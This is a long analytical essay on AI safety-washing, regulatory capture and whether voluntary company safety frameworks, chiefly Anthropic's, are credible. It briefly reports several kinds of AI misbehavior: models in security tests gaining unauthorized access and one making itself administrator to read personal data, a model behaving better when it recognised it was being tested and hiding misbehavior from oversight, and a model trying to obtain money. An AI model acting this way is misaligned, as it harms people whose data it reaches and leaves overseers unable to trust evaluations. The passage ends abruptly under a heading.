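The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing". For example, the oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. It has spent many millions on television advertisements about the preserve, which costs little to maintain. The preserve may well help the butterflies, but the advertisements give viewers a false impression of the company as a whole.

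In the late 2010s, critics of technology companies began to talk about ethics-washing. Companies were publishing principles about fairness and setting up ethics boards, but they still decided what to build based on launch dates and sales targets. Some people in AI ethics were using the term "safety-washing" by 2018, and it later spread to people worried about AI catastrophe. *Beware safety-washing*, a post for that second group, defined it as misleading people about whether a product is safe or whether safety is a big priority for a company.

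A company can safety-wash without lying, and its safety staff can be sincere. The objection concerns the gap between a company's reputation and its conduct, which is harder to measure for AI than for pollution. One reader who replied to *Beware safety-washing* agreed that companies would do it, but pointed out that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, while nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

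### Selective disclosure and decoupling

Scholars of greenwashing describe selective disclosure, or publishing the flattering results and leaving out the rest, as one of its two main forms. Suppose two developers each run ten safety tests, and one passes eight while the other passes five. If each publishes only five passes, both can report a perfect score. Readers can't tell which developer did better, and they won't know that results are missing unless they know how many tests were run.

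Even a company that discloses how many test runs it reviewed can leave out what kinds of runs they were. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations after reviewing 141,006 test runs, or about one incident in 47,000 runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House, asked in a follow-up letter which models, period and types of evaluation those runs covered. If only 1,000 of the runs could reach an outside system, the relevant rate would be 3 in 1,000.

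Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an outside review of the company's documents, found a similar pattern in what Anthropic published about training data. The company described how its web crawler behaves, for instance that it avoids password-protected pages, but did not make clear which specific sources it had used for its Claude 4 models.

The other mechanism is decoupling, a word sociologists have used since the 1970s for when an organization adopts a formal policy to satisfy outsiders but keeps it apart from its daily work. A decoupled framework would have thresholds, review dates and a responsible executive, but product managers would still release models when they liked. OpenAI's response to the employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach looks like decoupling, but Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 does not, because the policy changed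 what engineers built and when.

A model's test results can also fail to match its behavior, even if the company means well. *Safety Washing*, a technical paper, uses the term "safety-washing" for this problem, in which standard tests systematically make language models look safer than they are in real use.

### The case from AI ethics and accountability

Critics from AI ethics start with people whom AI systems are already harming. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as white defendants. It predicts crime only slightly better than untrained volunteers, so no capability threshold would apply to it. The harm came from who used the program and what power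 they had over the defendant.

A developer could follow its framework perfectly and never examine whether an employer monitors its staff with a cheap AI model, or whether a contractor underpays the people who label training data. Critics think this is convenient for the companies, because fixing discrimination, surveillance or bad working conditions would mean changing products and contracts they profit from now, while a promise about a future catastrophe may cost nothing for years.

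Critics also object to how the companies use the word "safety". Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) pointed out that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. If the companies' definition becomes standard, discrimination becomes a separate and apparently less urgent subject. AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research program, thought this was happening at the summit. It called the focus on frontier models a wrong turn that looked increasingly like safety-washing, and complained that world leaders had legitimized it.

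Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has applied this argument to Anthropic. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says that since its first policy, the company has focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on current problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. According to the article, people have used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. When Anthropic weakened its policy, Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

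Khlaaf also doubts some of the safeguards against catastrophic risks. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear…*, she calls a filter against nuclear weapons "security theater", because a model that never saw nuclear secrets in training has none to reveal. This argument was stronger when models mostly repeated their training data. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now tells investors its models "increasingly perform our research". A model that can do research may work out things that were not in its training data.

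The line between present and future harm has also become less clear. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One found a password, made itself an administrator and accessed someone's personal information. This was an ordinary privacy violation caused by the kind of autonomous hacking that frameworks are supposed to prevent.

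Critics are right that most frameworks leave out harms involving discrimination and labor, but it is hard to show that the frameworks took attention away from those harms. The European Union's AI Act covers both everyday uses of AI and the most capable models, so legislators can evidently deal with both.

Critics also object that companies judge themselves. Rost uses a definition from political theory under which an organization is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does and a competent body can demand explanations and impose consequences. A published framework helps outsiders see what a company does but does not create a body with power over the company. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, though these are one person's ratings.

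Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has proposed a system that could fill this gap. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, 2024) called for a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. Companies could still help write the rules, but they would not decide whether they had followed them. Wheeler's September 2026 piece for the Brookings Institution, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argued for making sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. A week after the White House accord, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objected that the accord let companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

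### What a reputation for safety is worth

Business customers give AI agents access to their files and accounts, so they need to trust the company that makes the agents. Its reputation matters so much because customers can't easily check how safe its products are. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that incidents with its agents could damage customers' trust. Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, accepts that the company has tried to keep its products safe but thinks troubling questions remain.

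Recruits also have to rely largely on a company's reputation until they start work. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic's safety reputation drew Jacob Coxon to the company, and that he resigned months later over its priorities. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Amodei may therefore be right about how responsible practices attract staff, but a reputation can attract people before they can see whether the company deserves it.

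Investors may see a company's commitment to safety as a drawback. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026) presents the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* said analysts might call the company slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a better model first.

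According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. Each extra dollar per share would bring Anthropic about $800 million more. It therefore needs to look to investors like a company that is safe enough not to be ruined by an accident and fast enough to beat its rivals.

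Mills reports that Anthropic, in its filing, says it expects its success to depend largely on developing the best frontier models, and concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic has also committed to about $750 billion in computing costs, and some of its contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the computing commitments equal about eleven years of revenue. Anthropic has to keep growing fast to pay for them, so it needs a steady flow of better models, and it still has to make the payments if it holds one back.

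Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wants the industry to slow. A safety-washing company would likely change its emphasis like this for investors, but it would probably also have left out the warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

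A reputation for being careful helps a company get its own ideas into law, and may make a stricter law seem less necessary. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic expects its position on safety might also bring extra scrutiny or disproportionate regulation.

### Telling washing from substance

One useful test is whether caution has led the company to give up something it wanted to keep. Outsiders learn little from a promise that requires no sacrifice, because anyone can make one.

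Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon meets this test. The company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and put off customers, however the court cases end. The refusal probably also won it some admirers, so the net effect on the company is unclear.

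This case complicates the arguments on both sides. Surveillance is one of the present harms that ethics critics accuse companies of neglecting, and Anthropic lost government business over its refusal to allow it. But the refusal concerned how customers use its models, which capability thresholds are not meant to govern. The case shows that the company will give up business for some of its principles, but not whether it would give up as much to keep a promise in its framework.

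Another test is whether a company publishes results that make it look bad. Anthropic did so in February 2026, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The post *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* explains that researchers found patterns inside the model that represented its knowledge of being tested. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more, especially by cooperating with people trying to misuse it. Opus 4.6 was also better than earlier models at hiding misbehavior from oversight. These findings undermine Anthropic's own safety tests, since some of the model's good behavior seems to depend on recognizing that it is being tested.

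Anthropic published the bad result, which is good evidence against selective disclosure. But the post's main complaint is that Anthropic released the model anyway, under the ASL-3 safeguards it already had. Publishing the result provides very little evidence about decoupling, because the people who write the report may have no influence over the launch.

The warnings in the share filing are weaker evidence of openness, because a company can face legal liability if it misleads investors about its risks. The State of AI makes the related point that talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic for years and helped distinguish it from competitors. The filing is better evidence that the company's managers believe their own warnings.

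Whether outsiders can check the claim also matters. Anthropic once withheld a model from public release because of what it said the model could do in computer security. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf objects that the company didn't compare the model with existing security tools or publish false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. She thinks withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from testing its claims. Ajder, another commentator in the article, found the claims substantial.

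Khlaaf is right that this case fails the test, although the claims may have been true and keeping a dangerous model private may have been sensible. Anthropic could have done that and still let independent experts test the model and publish their error rates.

The newer promises of outside access should be judged the same way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, notes that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review of its risk reports. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators will create meaningful oversight. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. For each of these, it would help to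 know whether the evaluators choose what to examine and whether they can publish a damaging finding without the company's permission.

### When a public standard helps the critics

Defenders of frameworks can reply with Christiano's argument that a published policy gives critics something specific to attack. Critics can check whether a company does what it said it would, even though nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

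Casar's letter shows how useful a company's own publications can be. Because Anthropic had disclosed its incidents, his office could list what the company still had not explained, including whether anyone had warned it beforehand, how one of its models had tried to obtain money, and how close the model came. Such precise questions would have been very hard to ask about a company that had published nothing.

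But Casar wrote a second letter because Anthropic had not fully answered his first, and a letter from one congressman can't force it to. This reply to the objection also fails if a standard is too vague to break, or if nobody outside the company can see what the company does. A company can even close the gap between its promise and its conduct by rewriting the promise as a goal.

Someone also has to be willing to point out the gap. In a discussion of *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, one commenter complained that many influential people in that community have personal or financial ties to AI companies. These people are also among the most likely to read a framework closely.

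The reply is least useful to the ethics critics. A framework that leaves out discrimination gives them no promise to compare with the company's conduct. If an employer's AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can't point to a commitment in the developer's framework that the developer broke.

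## The charge that industry-written rules protect incumbents

Ethics critics complain that the companies' promises cover too little. Accelerationists and libertarians worry more that if a government turns those promises into law, smaller developers would have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote for themselves and already meet. Economists call this regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Critics on the left also accuse AI companies of capture, but they think the companies use their influence to keep the rules weak.

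### Why a company might want regulation

The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political influence to use it to keep out new competitors.

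One of his examples was the US limits on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that started refining. Another example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines and had not approved a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

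Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An essay in ProMarket objects that he overclaimed. Some of his evidence complicates the theory. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they can benefit from regulation. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

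A company can also gain from a rule that doesn't formally keep anyone out. It supports a rule that costs the whole industry money because its rivals will find the cost harder to bear. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

Suppose that complying with an AI safety law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size, and that each developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit.

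| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $20 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $100 million | $90 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $2 billion | $1.99 billion |

The law halves the smallest developer's profit and barely affects the largest developer's. The largest may even gain. It needs $50 million in extra sales to earn back the $10 million the law costs it, and if the law drives ten of the smallest developers out of business, it needs to capture only 5% of their former sales. Real AI companies can be even bigger than the largest developer in this example. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes.

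A safety law can protect incumbents even if it makes people safer and no company lobbied for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. US regulators require proof that drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can. The cost of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Critics who show that a rule favors large companies therefore still have to show that it does more harm than good.

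### The accelerationist and libertarian case

In *AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". Fortune (2023) explained that devout Christians had wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining America, while gangsters stood to make fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely want to protect the public, and the bootleggers are large companies that would profit from rules their competitors can't afford.

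Andreessen also thinks the fears about AI are mistaken, so in his view the public would lose the benefits of competition under these rules and gain nothing in return. He wants large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they can and open-source AI to spread freely. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he opposes a protected cartel "insulated from market competition due to incorrect claims of AI risk".

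Rules modeled on company frameworks could be especially hard on open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Most company frameworks call for guarding the weights against theft, and some safeguards depend on monitoring how customers use the model. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither. A law that made those safeguards compulsory above some capability threshold would in effect ban open release above it. That might be the right policy for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove an important group of competitors to companies that sell access to closed models.

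Industry-written rules can favor incumbents even when companies act in good faith, because a company's honest advice can still reflect what it finds easy to do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that policymakers who know they don't understand AI seek advice from the companies that do. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says large AI companies often write their own regulation. Other groups could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI may threaten the interests of schools, lawyers, health care providers and media companies, which could then pressure a central regulator.

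This argument became a public fight in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

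Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei also rebutted the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House job, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

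Anthropic's best answer to this charge is in its statement endorsing California's SB 53. Anthropic praised the bill for exempting startups and smaller companies, which it said were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. But it also said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This makes the law look practical, but it also means the law adds very little burden for Anthropic.

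Many people on this side of the argument do not object to a framework as long as it stays voluntary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the White House accord in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Three months earlier, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) had warned that letting an agency decide which models were safe enough to release would probably lead to regulatory capture and political favoritism.

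Londoño still wanted some binding rules. In June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, even though the testing program was supposedly voluntary. Londoño called this "a licensing system in disguise", worse in some ways than an open one because nobody knew the standard or could appeal. Londoño proposed a clear statute, limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulator.

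A voluntary arrangement can also favor incumbents. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met at the White House and agreed to a new voluntary framework for government reviews of their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs. A startup can't prepare for a review when only its larger competitors have seen the rules, as it could for a published law like SB 53.

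### The charge that companies keep the rules weak

Andreessen and Sacks fear rules that are too strict for small companies. Critics on the left fear rules that are too lenient for large ones. An early study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), examined both possibilities. Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. None of them worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. These were the channels of influence they named most often:

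| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering the debate toward some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers that policymakers rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Shaping what policymakers learn about the industry | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious companies | 7 |
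| Media capture | Influencing the coverage that policymakers read | 7 |

A safety framework is mainly a tool for setting the agenda. Legislators who start from a company's list of dangers can more easily overlook whatever the company left out.

Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. One gave the example of limiting regulation to industry self-regulation, which is what opponents of voluntary frameworks fear. But most did not think that companies had already captured US policy. Wei and colleagues warned against declaring capture while the debate continued, and they doubted the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of it, including Andreessen's firm. The study is almost three years old, and its interviews record informed impressions, which can't show how much influence the companies actually had.

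In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. This is good evidence that companies use many methods to influence regulation, but journalists tend to write about the more scandalous cases, and these attempts may fail.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law. This supports the left's charge better than Sacks's. It doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause, because legislators also had honest doubts about which safeguards worked.

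### What the laws and drafts show

One expert Wei interviewed said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act before the Code of Practice was drafted, by widening the exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold that defines the most advanced ones. Independent experts then wrote the Code, taking comments from about a thousand participants. AI developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticized as privileged access.

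At least one change to the Code suited the companies. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final list names only weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are close to the subjects of the companies' own frameworks. The drafters may have had other reasons for narrowing the list. The Code is still stricter than either of the American state laws, and Meta refused to sign it, so if the companies tried to capture the drafting, they only partly succeeded.

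SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds count strongly against the charge that Anthropic supported it to burden startups. The smallest company in the example above earns far less than $500 million a year, so it would not need a framework. Compliance costs are highest relative to revenue for companies just above the revenue threshold, but they are probably much less than $10 million because SB 53 requires no outside audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who favor light regulation, also argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

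The exemption reduces safety because a startup with billions from investors and almost no revenue could train a very capable model without having to write a framework. Small companies also have political influence, as Stigler's refiners did, so a legislature may exempt them whether or not doing so is safe.

Anthropic's earlier lobbying is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. In 2024, when California was considering the stricter SB 1047, the company proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a passage that a reader quoted in *Re: Anthropic’s suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of telling them in advance which precautions to take. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs would be unlikely to ask for this. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid such costs itself,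 although its stated reason, that developers were still working out the best practices, was also true.

By 2026 the companies had begun to write their own proposals for federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published one on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on frontier AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, circulating it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The draft is unusually good evidence because it shows what a company wanted before legislators had changed it.

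Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

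The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would override SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could make the rules stricter.

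Little of this would raise a rival's costs. Developers would need outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price, which a startup could probably afford. The draft fits the left's charge much better. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Both would have overridden the same state laws, but the FRONTIER Act required licensed evaluators and made it easier to block a dangerous model.

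A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to review such decisions, because the government had already forced its models off the market once and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. A narrow list of risks and a court hearing are also close to what Londoño had asked for in July. A libertarian could reasonably see these clauses as due process, although safety advocates saw them as capture.

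Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had reported on the company's policy proposals in June, but the October draft made that power very hard to use.

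Bullock's worry about cheap audits also applies to some libertarian proposals. In another Cato article, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) prefers several competing private evaluators to a single industry body, because a single body could decide which developers may compete. To prevent a race toward weak standards, Frazier would have the government set a minimum standard and intervene when an evaluator repeatedly misses serious risks. Anthropic's draft included competing evaluators but not the government minimum.

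### Telling capture from expertise

Companies often know things that legislators need to know, so their influence on a law isn't enough to show capture. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires a result that harms the public interest. Whether a law does that is hard to settle, because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

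Stigler's study of truck weight limits shows how difficult it can be to separate an industry's interests from the public's. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance business, and Stigler found that limits were lower where railroads faced more of this competition. But limits were also lower where the roads were worse, and the public had a good reason to protect bad roads, so lobbying and sensible policy probably both shaped the rules. Together with the number of trucks on farms, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

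For AI laws, the most useful evidence would be a record of which changes each company requested and why. If independent engineers agreed that a requirement was unworkable, the request to remove it probably reflected expertise. For example, Anthropic's old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher would have made a bad law, and the company was well placed to know that. The removal of outside audits from SB 53 is harder to defend on grounds of expertise, because the earlier draft had already allowed for the shortage of auditors. Public comments on proposed rules provide part of this record, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how those comments bring evidence to regulators.

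A company's advice is also more credible when following it would cost the company more than its rivals. The security provisions in Anthropic's draft could make models safer, but they may not meet this test. Anthropic has already invested heavily in protecting its model weights, so a rival with weaker security might have to spend more to comply.

Researchers could look for barriers to entry directly. Stigler counted trucking licenses, which declined for decades while trucks carried far more freight. For SB 53, researchers could count the new developers that cross its thresholds and check whether others avoid training larger models to stay exempt. The law has applied for less than a year, so there is not much to count yet.

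Governments can reduce the problem before that evidence is available. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let developers advise on the rules but have the government set them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry. Officials who can run their own evaluations don't have to rely on companies to tell them which safeguards are feasible.

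## Whether a promise without a penalty can be believed

Most of the case for frameworks depends on people believing that companies will follow them. A published standard makes a rival more cautious only if the rival expects the company to keep to it, and recruits who choose a company for its policy are counting on the same thing. But until 2026 no AI law punished a developer for breaking its own framework. Even under California's law, a developer can drop a promise by publishing a new version and the reasons for the change.

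### When promising costs nothing

Suppose outsiders can't distinguish between two kinds of AI company. Both promise to pause if their safeguards fall behind, but the careful kind will keep the promise and the careless kind will break it. Both gain equally from being believed, through easier recruiting, more customers and friendlier legislators. Neither loses anything by breaking the promise.

Careful and careless companies will both make the promise. If half of all companies are careful, then half of those making the promise are careful too, and the public learns nothing from hearing it. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because companies lose nothing by making or breaking it.

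Suppose that outsiders catch one breach in five, and that a company pays a penalty when they do. With a penalty of 40, a careless company expects to lose 8, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it still promises. The penalty has to exceed 50 before careless companies do better by staying silent. Better detection would lower this threshold. If evaluators working inside the company caught four breaches in five, any penalty above 12.5 would be enough.

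A smaller penalty can still help if people are skeptical of promises. Suppose a promise is worth 10 to a company when people are certain it is sincere, but only 5 when they put the chance at 50%. With a penalty of 40, careless companies will make the promise only until the public's confidence falls to 80%, because a promise is then worth 8, the same as the expected penalty. Confidence reaches that level when a quarter of careless companies promise. Hearing a promise would still raise the public's confidence from 50% to 80%. With a penalty of 25 or less, all careless companies would promise and confidence would stay at 50%.

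Very large penalties deter careful companies as well as careless ones from making promises, because outsiders sometimes accuse a careful company by mistake. If this happens one time in twenty, a penalty above 200 will deter careful companies. If vague thresholds raise the rate to one in ten, a penalty above 100 will. Frameworks face this difficulty in practice, since Anthropic has often been unable to tell whether its own models had crossed a threshold.

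### What a reputation can enforce

A company that faces no fine for breaking a promise can still lose people's trust. Suppose that trust is worth 10 in each period, and a company that breaks its promise loses all of it from the next period on. Companies care less about later periods, partly because they would rather have money now and partly because they may not exist by then. If a company values each period at 0.8 times the one before, the trust it could lose is worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + ..., or 40 in total. At 0.5 times, the total is only 10.

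The promise holds as long as the gain from breaking it is smaller than that total.

| Weight on each later period | Value of future trust | Gain from breaking: 5 | Gain: 30 | Gain: 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| 0.8 | 40 | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| 0.5 | 10 | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |

A promise can therefore hold for years and then fail, even if the same people run the company and their values haven't changed. The gain from breaking it may grow, for instance because a pause would now give up a much larger market. The company may also come to expect the race to end soon. If it thinks only two more periods matter, it has just 14.4 to lose, even at a weight of 0.8. This is a serious concern in AI, where Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". A chief executive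 who believes the next two years will decide how AI turns out has little reason to care about the company's reputation in the 2040s.

These totals assume that everyone notices a breach. If outsiders notice only one breach in five, a company that would lose 40 if caught has an expected loss of 8. Reputation therefore enforces a promise not to release a model better than a promise to test it thoroughly, because everyone can see a release.

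A company may also lose less trust by openly rewriting a promise than by breaking it. This matters for Anthropic's promise to pause, the best-known test of a framework's credibility.

### The promise Anthropic made

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that when a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger cited this passage, called the conditions "very clear" and said the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

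The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

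Many people outside the company still understood the promise as firm, and some heard this from its staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He says some employees said they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't.

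This is one person's account of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely supports it. Thomas wrote that much of the first policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now takes. He called this poor judgment and accepted some of the blame. Hubinger says his comment was only about where the policy drew its lines, and that he never said Anthropic wouldn't move them.

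Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had described the commitments this way before.

Anthropic benefited from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who worried about safety. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, though less than earlier talk that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The cheap-talk model predicts these gains, and Anthropic received them well before it would have had to pause.

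### What replaced it

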